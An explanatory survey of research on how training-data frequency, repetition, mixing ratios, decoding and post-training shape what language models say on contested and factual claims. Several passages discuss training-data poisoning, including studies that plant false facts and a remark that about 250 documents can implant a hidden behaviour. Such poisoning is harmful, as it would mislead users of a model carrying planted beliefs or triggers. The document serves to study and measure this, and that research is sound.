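# How small fractions of pretraining data shape what language models say on contested claims

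## What a small fraction is a fraction of, and what counts as a stance

Large language models are programs that continue text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and most of what they say about the world comes from a training corpus of web pages, academic papers, code and reference works, often billions of documents. On nearly any disputed question, such as which side started a border war or whether the state should pay for childcare, the documents that take a position make up a tiny part of that corpus. Models still answer such questions, and their answers often favor one side. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found political text in every open corpus it sampled, and *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported that state-controlled media can shape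 model outputs through the training data.

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next; *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the formal version. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. This procedure doesn't label sentences true or false, so a page that affirms a claim and a page that denies it train the model in the same way, each making its own wording more probable.

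Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this stage for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. A shorter stage on 100 billion selected tokens followed. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example dialogues and data that mark one answer as better than another. Developers can also give a pretrained model more next-token training on new text, which is called continued pretraining. Many experimenters use it because it takes far less compute than training from scratch.

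### Corpus share, topic share and exposure count

Suppose a corpus has 1 billion documents and 10,000 of them discuss some dispute, with 9,000 taking one side and 1,000 taking the other. The larger side's corpus share, its fraction of all documents, is 0.0009%. Its topic share, its fraction of the documents that take any side, is 90%. Its exposure count is the number of times its claim appears during training, including repeats and paraphrases. That count would be 9,000 if each of its documents stated the claim once and was used once in training.

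The three numbers move independently, as a few changes to the invented corpus show.

| Change to the corpus | Corpus share | Topic share | Exposure count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0009% | 90% | 9,000 |
| Add 1 billion documents on unrelated matters | 0.00045% | 90% | 9,000 |
| Add 8,000 documents for the other side | 0.0009% | 50% | 9,000 |
| Show 2,000 of the 9,000 documents seven times each | 0.0009% (0.0021% counting copies) | 90% (95% counting copies) | 21,000 |

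The last row is close to how developers build a corpus. They first remove copies. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues cut the number of web pages from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion by removing exact duplicates, then to 9.7 billion with further passes for near-copies and repeated passages. Developers then repeat some of the text that an automatic classifier rates highly. In one example curve from the Olmo 3 report, the bottom 40% of documents by quality are discarded and the top 5% are repeated seven times. This can increase a model's exposure to a claim in polished reference prose while removing the same claim from forum posts, and neither change can be seen by counting pages on the open web.

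Deduplication also misses many repeats. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that even aggressively cleaned corpora keep near-duplicates, paraphrased templates and pages with the same meaning. If fifty outlets rewrite a wire story, it may remain in the corpus as fifty documents. A source's share also depends on whether one counts tokens or documents. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 mix but about 0.11% of its documents.

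These quantities are easy to confuse in the experimental literature, much of which studies poisoning, which means placing text in training data to change what the model does. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) reports a "poison ratio" between 10% and 100%. Its continued-pretraining corpus contained only statements of the facts under test, true or false, so the ratio is a topic share. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives its rates as a fraction of training tokens, which is a corpus share. A 10% rate in the first study therefore can't be compared directly with a 0.1% rate in the second. Ceron and colleagues use a rescaled topic share, calculated by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and dividing by their sum. The invented example would score +0.8 on this measure.

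### Kinds of claim

A contested claim is a statement on which the documents in the corpus disagree, whether or not one side is demonstrably right. Some contested claims concern settled facts that some documents contradict, such as the capital of France or the atomic number of gold. Others concern facts such as the death toll of a massacre, where a true answer exists but the available accounts conflict and a reader may have no way to choose between them. Still others are political or moral claims that no archive would settle, such as the statement that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week, which Ceron and colleagues put to models.

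Most controlled experiments use settled facts because the experimenter knows the right answer and can score the model automatically. Churina and colleagues trained on 52 items of general knowledge, mathematics, chemistry and translation, each with a plausible wrong answer, such as "ball" instead of "puck" for hockey. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested 50 factual errors and 50 preferences between commercial rivals such as Netflix and Amazon Prime Video. Product preferences have no correct answer, but few people would call them political or moral disputes.

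These experiments did not test the other kinds of claim, so their results could understate or overstate how much added text would affect what models say about them. Almost all of the corpus agrees on the capital of France, so a false statement about it is heavily outnumbered. The corpus is already split on a live dispute, so a modest amount of added text might have more effect. But post-training often teaches models to be guarded about politics and seldom about hockey, so the same added text on a political dispute might change the model without changing its answers much.

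### Three ways to measure a stance

A stance is the side of a contested claim that a model favours consistently across wordings of the question. Consistency is part of the definition because one answer to one prompt shows very little. Researchers measure stances in roughly three ways.

The most direct method skips the model's written answer and compares the probabilities of two answers that the experimenter wrote in advance. For a prompt *x* and competing answers *y*⁺ and *y*⁻, Churina and colleagues compute

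$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x), \qquad \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The second formula adds up the log-probability of each token in the answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60 and "Marseille" 0.03, the difference in log-probability is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. Any positive difference counts as a preference for *y*⁺. The method works on base models, doesn't need a judge and detects shifts too small to change the written answer.

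The score allows only two outcomes, but when Churina and colleagues also sorted the models' written answers, typically 25–35% matched neither candidate. Length also affects the score, since each extra token can only lower the sum of log-probabilities. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* largely avoids the length problem by comparing a completion with the same completion after swapping the two names in it, averaged over 20 pairs that were absent from training. A famous name may still be more probable than an obscure one without any planted text, so the score needs a comparison with a model that never saw that text.

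Surveys are the more familiar approach: ask the model whether it agrees with a statement, many times over. Ceron and colleagues took 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They wrote each in six versions, including a negation and a reversal of meaning, combined these with 12 sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each of the resulting 72 prompts. That makes 2,160 answers per statement. The stance of model *m* on policy *p* is then

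$$\text{Stance}(p,m) = \frac{1}{|J_p|} \sum_{j \in J_p} a_{p,j}\, r_{m,j}$$

where *J_p* is the set of statements that bear on the policy and that the model answered, *a* is +1 or −1 according to whether agreement with statement *j* favours or opposes the policy, and *r* is the model's response between −1 and +1. A result near either end means the model holds to one side through all the rewording.

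A result near zero is harder to interpret. The model may alternate between agreeing and disagreeing, firmly back half the statements and reject the rest, or not understand the question. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of eight open-weight models in 14 languages, found the smallest models near the centre of the political map and attributed this to a failure to engage with the statements. Rewording a question can change even a capable model's answer. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), every model changed its stance on at least one topic under simple paraphrase, and Mistral reversed its stance in 11 cases. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found that two common metrics correlate only weakly with each other, and recommends using more than one metric and sampling dozens of answers per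 question.

In the third approach, the model writes freely and a judge, usually another language model, evaluates the text. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of invented violations of international law, then swapped the names of the aggressor and the target. An even-handed model should produce the same analysis both times. The judge scored each pair of answers from 0 to 3 on each of five kinds of unequal treatment, including loaded wording and the assignment of blame. Judges are sensitive to which answer they read first, so each pair was judged in both orders. Any two long answers differ somewhat, so the study also tested fictional countries and pairs of countries without a recent conflict as controls, to distinguish bias from ordinary inconsistency. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls, by 0.50 to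 2.11 points on a 15-point scale.

Judges also make mistakes. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) checked their judge against human readers and found it right on 31 of 35 replies to politicians' posts and 28 of 35 comments that quoted the post. With samples this small, the true accuracy could be quite a bit higher or lower.

### How far the measures disagree

The stance a model expresses often depends on how it is measured. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) put contentious questions to ten models, both as multiple choice and as open questions. For the seven open-weight models, the two scores correlated at only 0.58 and fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of matched cases. Osman and colleagues asked about the same posts in seven ways: five multiple-choice questions, a reply and a quoted comment. In a test of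 2,000 cases with Google's Gemma 3 12B, they dropped every case where fewer than four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed, which left 1,460. Multiple choice, reply and quoted comment all gave the same stance in 48.9% of those, or a little over a third of the original cases.

Not all of this is instability in the model. Two annotators reviewed 30 of the disagreements, covering 90 answers. They found that the judge had mislabelled only three answers, but that 22 agreed or disagreed weakly or with qualifications, and ten more answers missed the post's central claim. Hedged answers can fall into different categories without any change in what the model tends to favour.

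Token probabilities also differ from written answers, particularly after post-training. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the probability of the first token of a multiple-choice answer with the text the model then wrote. It found that the first token heavily misrepresented the text, especially on topics where a refusal was likely. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) points to research in which token probabilities, sampled answers and a model's own stated distribution of opinion fit human survey data to different degrees.

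Refusals can leave very little to measure. In the pilot for *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), the judges classed 527 of 700 answers as refusals and disagreed about another 28, so only 145 received a score. Neutral answers cause a milder version of the same problem. In the comparison by Osman and colleagues, post-training raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, and less steeply for the Llama and Qwen models. That increase would appear as a weaker stance in a survey score but might hardly change the log-probabilities of two fixed answers.

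### What the prompt does to the answer

The wording of a question can change which side a model takes. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed only the loaded terms in questions, for example replacing "illegal immigrants" with "undocumented migrants". This reversed the model's side in 16.9% of question pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Among recent models, the reversal rate on multiple-choice questions was 20.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and at most 0.9% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Loaded premises shifted answers more than loaded terms did, with average gaps of 1.14 and 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Experiments on training data therefore have to give identical prompts to the models they compare. Otherwise, researchers may mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the training documents.

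An outright argument in the prompt changes answers even more. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, gave four models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, with and without a short argument for or against each one. On a scale from −2 to +2, answers shifted by about 0.5 to 1.4 points on average, depending on the model and the set-up. These figures probably overstate the arguments' effect, because they are absolute differences that include random variation between runs. DeepSeek-R1's average position barely moved when the arguments supported the proposition, from 0.39 to 0.35, but fell to −0.53 when they opposed it. The models were mostly small and are now old, and the prompt pressed them to give an opinion.

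Answers shifted more on some claims than on others. They did not change on whether one's own race is superior or whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public. They changed easily on whether punishment should matter more than rehabilitation, and on whether charity helps the disadvantaged better than social security does. Kaur attributes some of the resistance to change, on subjects such as pornography and child abuse, to safety training.

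## How often a statement must appear before a model learns it

A claim in the training data can affect a model's answers only if the model learns it. If no document disputes the claim, as with a minor poet's birthplace, whether the model learns it depends mostly on how often it appears. Models fail to learn most claims that appear only a few times. The number of appearances needed varies with the model's size, the wording of the text and the rest of the training data.

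### Document counts and accuracy

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents relevant to each question. They counted a document as relevant if name-recognition software found both the subject of the question and the answer in it, such as Dante and Florence. The largest model they tested, a BLOOM model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant, and more than 55% when 10,000 were.

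People who had the source text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that had few. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, which made the second model slightly worse overall, but the pattern is still good evidence that the relevant documents caused the first model's higher accuracy.

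Counting relevant documents can overstate how often a model sees a fact. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of their relevant documents by hand, only 33% contained enough to answer the question, so 10,000 relevant documents might hold 3,300 statements of the fact. Searching for an exact sentence gives only a minimum, because it misses reprints that have a curly quote or a line break in a different place, as *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) counted more carefully by tagging the people, places and things mentioned in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team". They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on the text. The number of passages that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer predicted accuracy better than the number that mentioned either one alone, and better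 than Wikipedia page views.

Larger models show the same dependence. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Their formula for the quality of the answers is

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation across 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. Because both enter as logarithms, a larger model can make up for a rarer topic. But *S* comes from a catalogue of publications, and a topic with more publications also has more facts to learn, so the formula can't tell us how many exposures a single fact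 needs.

### What one exposure does

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how models learn individual facts. They resumed the pretraining of partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They inserted some passages once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart. After each exposure, the probability of the correct words rose sharply, then fell as training continued on other text. Each repetition left the probability higher than before, so the model accumulated knowledge through small gains, even though it partly forgot each one.

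If *R(t)* is the fraction of the gain that remains *t* steps after its peak, the forgetting roughly followed

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

with *a* mostly around 0.2. A model therefore loses as much of the gain between steps 100 and 200 as it does between steps 1,000 and 2,000. If the fact returns before the gain has gone, the gains add up. If the gap is too long, each exposure starts again from nothing, and further training at the same frequency doesn't help. Chang and colleagues call this longest useful gap the learnability threshold. They inferred it by extending the fitted line to zero, so its existence is better supported than any particular value for it.

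The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one. Models later in pretraining gained no more than those at earlier stages. Chang and colleagues suggest that long training on varied text helps mainly because more facts appear often enough for the model to retain them.

In a small but well-controlled experiment, *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) inserted biographies of 20,000 invented people into web text to make a corpus of 1 billion tokens, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. Models of about 40 million parameters rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures.

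Even these figures depend on technical choices. When Lu and Zhang simulated training with 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use to save computing power, the model needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall as with 16-bit arithmetic. Its loss on ordinary web text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, was only about 2% higher, so a developer who watched only the loss would hardly notice that the model was missing rare facts.

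Models can also forget facts that appear often in their training data. Gottesman and colleagues compared successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Their 1-billion-parameter model forgot 5.2% of facts whose subject and answer appeared together more than 1,000 times, and learned 8% of facts where the two appeared together one to ten times.

### The critical mixing ratio

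Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models only on invented biographies to measure how much they could store. When each fact appeared around 1,000 times in training, the models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, so the amount learned grew in proportion to model size. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed similar biographies with web text, as a real corpus would, and found that the amount learned no longer grew in proportion to model size.

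Each invented person had a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The wording varied each time a biography appeared. To test recall, Gu and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it supplied the right city. They varied the mixing ratio, the biographies' share of the training tokens.

A model of 70 million parameters, trained with 320,000 biographies, recalled almost nothing at ratios from 10% to 25% and improved steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies scored near zero at 30% and about 80% at 40%. Models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps. Longer training barely helped below the critical ratio. At 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, which repeated each biography about 3,000 times,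 and it still recalled almost none of them.

Their explanation is that a model has limited room, and training uses that room where it reduces the loss most. Suppose a model can store *M* bits. Let *p* be how often any one fact comes up within the biographies, and *r* the mixing ratio. Storing one more bit about the biographies then lowers the overall loss by *rp*. The alternative is to store one more bit about web text, on which the loss follows a power law in model size, *C + AM*^(−α), with constants *C*, *A* and *α*. The slope of that curve gives the value of the extra bit. Storing biographies is worthwhile only if

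$$rp > (1-r)\,\alpha A\, M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

All the biographical facts have the same frequency, so they all become worth storing at nearly the same point, which produces the jump. A larger model has already learned the most useful regularities of web text, so another bit is worth less there and the facts need less frequency to compete. For a fact that makes up a small part of the corpus, the lowest frequency at which the model learns it is

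$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies that appeared at widely different frequencies and together made up 1% of the corpus. The threshold frequency fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152, compared with the 1.283 predicted from a separate measurement of how web-text loss falls with size. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, the popularity a fact needed for a model to learn it also generally fell as models grew, though the slope differed between families and Gu and colleagues estimated popularity from Wikipedia page views.

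Spacing may explain much of why one small model learned facts in a few dozen exposures while another failed after 3,000. In the failed run, each biography appeared about once every 170 million tokens. In Lu and Zhang's corpus, a person who appeared ten times came up every 100 million tokens, and one who appeared 100 times came up every 10 million. The two experiments also differ in model size, training length and number of people, so the comparison is rough. But both the forgetting curve and the capacity argument imply that an exposure count means little without knowing how much other text comes between exposures.

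These are different explanations for a minimum frequency, and both may be right. The predicted and measured exponents nearly match, which favours the capacity argument, but that argument assumes a fully trained model and a list of unrelated facts. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) also divides a fixed capacity among kinds of text, but it assumes that the loss on every kind follows a power law, so each kind gets at least some capacity and there is no sudden threshold. I expect a less sharp threshold for a political position than for a birth date, because a political position shares vocabulary and reasoning with a lot of other text.

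 Poisoning experiments are another reason for caution, since about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of several sizes.

### Copies, paraphrases and favoured sources

A model learns differently from ten copies of a passage than from ten differently worded versions. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, exact copies raised the probability of the right words more at first, but the model then forgot faster, and the two methods ended at a similar level. Copies also led the model to learn the exact wording more than the fact itself, which may partly explain why removing duplicates improves models.

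Too much repetition can reduce performance. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), performance improved with exact repeats up to about 20 exposures, then fell sharply. With paraphrases, it kept rising until about 40, so 20 exposures is not a universal limit. The benefit of paraphrasing appeared only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, and it nearly vanished when each training step included more general text.

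Varied wording also makes a fact easier for a model to use. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) further trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. After training on one repeated sentence, the models often gave roughly the right answer but not the exact one, so they scored 26–28 points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. Training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact cut the gap to 3–4 points.

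A model can even store a fact but fail to produce it because the request has an unfamiliar form. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) tested a model on facts it had seen only as statements. When all the other facts in training were also statements, the model never produced the right answer in a list format. Its accuracy rose to 38% when 5% of the target facts, none of them in the test, appeared in request formats, and to 74% when 20% did. When the 5% appeared in extra paraphrased statements instead, accuracy was only 0.3%. A wrong answer to a quiz question therefore doesn't prove that the training text had no effect.

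Developers can increase exposure by giving a favoured source more weight, but that leaves less room for other data. When Gu and colleagues raised the biographies to 30% of the mix for their 410-million-parameter model, its average score on general tests fell by 2.09 points and it still recalled almost no biographies. Removing some biographies worked better, because each remaining one appeared more often in training. The model recalled about 40% of the full set when they kept 56% of the biographies, but almost none when they kept 62.5%.

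Shorter wording has a similar effect. Gu and colleagues added one-line summaries to a set of real Wikipedia biographies while keeping the whole set at 10% of the training mix. Once the summaries amounted to 30% of the original biographies' tokens, the model learned about 20 times as many facts. A model can therefore learn much more from one source than from another with the same share of the training tokens.

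### Other names and other languages

Seeing a fact under one name only partly helps a model recall it under another. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Pythia-12B's accuracy rose with both the overall frequency of a person or thing and the frequency of the particular name used in the question, though overall frequency mattered more.

The number of documents a model needs to learn a fact seems to vary widely by language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated at 0.93 with the chance of correct recall. The document count that best separated recalled facts from missed ones was 108 for English, 370 for Russian, 502 for Chinese and 3,485 for Arabic. These cut-offs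 are rough guides, because they classified only 60–84% of facts correctly, depending on the language. The model also recalled some facts that were rare in a language, largely because the English versions were common. This transfer was limited and mostly involved names.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured the transfer directly by inserting invented facts into bilingual training text. When they questioned a 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic in one of those languages, an exposure to the fact in the other language helped 0.9% as much as an exposure in the language of the question. A hundred Arabic documents would therefore help an English answer about as much as one English document. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% in a model of 7 billion parameters, so larger models may transfer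 more between languages.

Grammar and culture can't be the whole explanation. Gaber and colleagues also trained a model on two copies of English that had identical text patterns but separate tokens, and found no transfer between them. When they forced matching tokens to share half of their internal representation, transfer rose to 82.7%. A single exposure count for the whole corpus can therefore be badly misleading for a claim that circulates mainly in one language.

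### Answering by frequency

Models can also use frequency in place of knowledge. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models at many points during training questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They then tested which of three things best predicted the model's choice: which name had appeared more often in training so far, the order of the names in the question, or which country was actually larger.

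Small models with 163 million parameters at first chose the country whose name appeared more often in the training data. They then tended to choose by position in the question, and only later, if at all, chose the correct answer. They never learned the task when worked comparisons made up 0.01% of the training data, but they did at 0.1%. When Chan and colleagues evened out how often the countries appeared, the early preference for frequent names weakened and the models learned the task sooner. This also changed the subject matter of the text, which may account for some of the effect.

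The order was much the same in OLMo-2 models trained on ordinary text. At the earliest checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or lower item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never progressed beyond choosing by position, but the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models learned to compare countries by area.

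The small models kept some preference for frequent names throughout training, and were still more accurate when the right answer was also the more common name. If this carries over to disputes, a model might favour a well-known party without having been trained on any argument for it. This is a guess, because Chan and colleagues tested only comparisons with a correct answer.

Frequency also affects how often a model keeps to an answer when the prompt contradicts it. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models prompts that stated a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, then asked for the capital. The more often a country appeared in the training corpus, the more often the model gave the real capital. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, also gave the real capital more often. Similarly,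 Gottesman and colleagues found that their model was most likely to accept a false answer when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training.

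## How a model chooses between conflicting accounts

When a model's training data includes two accounts of the same event often enough for it to learn both, nothing in pretraining specifies which one it should repeat. In theory, it should assign each account a probability that roughly matches the account's share of the corpus, and a fair amount of evidence fits that prediction. Models also depart from it in several ways, most of which favor the larger or more consistent side.

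### Matching the shares in the corpus

Take a passage that some documents continue with answer A and the rest with answer B. Let *p* be the share that continue with A, and *q* the probability that the model gives to A. For each document, the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual continuation. The average loss is therefore

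$$L(q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

and it is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{dL}{dq} = -\frac{p}{q} + \frac{1-p}{1-q} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = p$$

The curve bends upwards everywhere between 0 and 1, so it has no other minimum. If 60% of the documents give A, the loss is 0.673 at *q* = 0.6, 0.693 at *q* = 0.5 and 0.984 at *q* = 0.9. At *q* = 0.9, the model has a very low loss on six documents in ten, but such a high loss on the other four that its average loss is worse than if it treated the answers as equally likely.

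The same holds for any number of answers. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the loss exceeds its lowest possible value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities equal those in the data, whether or not A is true.

Here *p* is a topic share, so documents on other topics don't enter the calculation. They can still keep a model from learning a rare claim at all. When that happens to the minority account, the model gives it almost no probability and gives the majority account more than its share.

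The share also depends on the context. If encyclopedia pages favour A by nine to one and forum posts favour B, the same model should lean towards A after encyclopedia-like text and towards B after forum-like text. A question typed into a chatbot doesn't closely resemble either, so counting documents gives only a rough estimate of the relevant *p*.

Real models approximate this baseline, and base models come closer to it than assistants. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, meaning that its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. They reason that if scaling a whole group of probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum. OpenAI's charts, which they reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.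 They note that models may become less calibrated after post-training, and that base models can reproduce the factual errors in their corpora, as the baseline implies.

*How far can bias go?* (2024) compared OLMo 7B with its own training data. The base model's pairings of gender and occupation correlated strongly with those in the pretraining text, whatever the prompt or decoding method. The match was not exact, since the base model under-represented women in male-dominated fields. Both post-trained versions over-represented women.

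### How decoding exaggerates the majority

A probability of 0.6 is not yet an answer. The software that runs the model still has to pick a token, a step known as decoding. The usual control is the temperature, *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$q_T = \frac{q^{1/T}}{q^{1/T} + (1-q)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, a model with *q* = 0.6 gives A in 60% of its answers. At a temperature of 0.5, the share rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, gives A every time.

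| Share of documents giving A | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.7% | 100% |

The table describes an idealized model that matches its corpus exactly and whose choice of account depends on a single token. Such a model can give the same side in every answer when its corpus is split 51 to 49. The account it gives doesn't need a majority. If 40% of documents support A and six rival accounts have 10% each, greedy decoding gives A, although most of the corpus contradicts it.

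The effect can be much smaller when averaged over many prompts. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) found that greedy decoding raised the female share in a Qwen model's output only from 78.6% to 81.7%. If the female share had been 78.6% for every prompt, greedy decoding would have raised it to 100%. Presumably most prompts already leaned heavily one way, and some of them leaned male. *How far can bias go?* also found that decoding had only a small effect on gender shares. Someone who repeats one fixed question is therefore likely to see more lopsided answers than someone who varies the wording.

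Raising the temperature weakens a strong lean but doesn't remove it. By the formula above, a 90% lean falls only to 81% at a temperature of 1.5. *B-score* (2025) put questions to GPT-4o 1,000 times at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. At 0, the model always gave its most likely answer. At 1.5, its answers varied more but still favoured the number 7 on one question and Biden on another.

Finished assistants can give more uniform answers than their training text would suggest. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and asked for one-word replies. On average, the most common answer to a prompt made up 63% of the replies. It would have made up 12% if the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in general text. Of 828 answers about vegetables, 92% were "carrot" and only 4 answers were "potato",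 although "potato" is the more common word. Among the open models whose intermediate versions Parikh could test, the largest single shift towards the common answers came with supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example dialogues.

This is weaker evidence against the baseline than it looks, because a model that matched its corpus would reproduce how often "carrot" appears as an example of a vegetable, which general word counts don't measure.

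### Consistent errors and scattered ones

None of the factors described so far favours true accounts over false ones. A true account may still have an advantage because there are many ways to be wrong. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favour right answers over wrong ones that appear equally often in the training data.

The main corpora each contained 5,000 maths problems. Every problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, so a step might end in 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15. In the other, the wrong solutions followed a single false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) into *ab* + *c*. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on each version and measured

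$$s = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

where *s* is the correct solution's share, *c* is the probability that the model gives to that solution, and the *w* terms are the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have written for the problem, 12 on average for the random errors. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%.

When the alternatives were random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability. On a second corpus, built differently, the figure was 59.4%. Smaller models showed no such preference on the first corpus, partly because they gave a lot of probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training, which lowers the score. On the second corpus, models with 12 million parameters or more showed the preference.

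No model size showed a preference for the correct solution over one that followed consistent false rules. Scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. They fell slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to be more probable. When the lengths matched, scores were 46.7–49.3%.

The same thing happened with ordinary prose. Krestnikov made the same substitutions throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". After training on an even mix of true and altered text, the models assigned a higher probability to the true paragraph than to the altered one in only 45.9–48.7% of pairs.

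### Why comparing pairs overstates the effect

The usual test in this field compares the correct answer with only one wrong answer, which can make a model's preference for the correct answer look much stronger than it is. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and splits the other 50% evenly among 12 possible errors, so that each error has about 4%. When the test compares the correct solution with one of these errors, the correct solution has 92% of their combined probability, even though the model is equally likely to give a right or wrong answer overall.

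Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model showed this to a lesser degree. Compared only with the error that appeared in the corpus, the correct solution held 77.6% of the probability and was more probable per token in 87.4% of pairs. Measured from 50%, these preferences are three and four times as large as the one shown by the full sum.

In an experiment with a 3.5-million-parameter model, Krestnikov replaced the single false rule with two and chose between them at random for each problem. The share of pairs won by the correct solution rose from 47.0% to 79.1%, but its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. An earlier version of the paper used the increase in pairs won as its main evidence that models prefer whichever account they can compress into simpler rules. Krestnikov has since withdrawn that claim.

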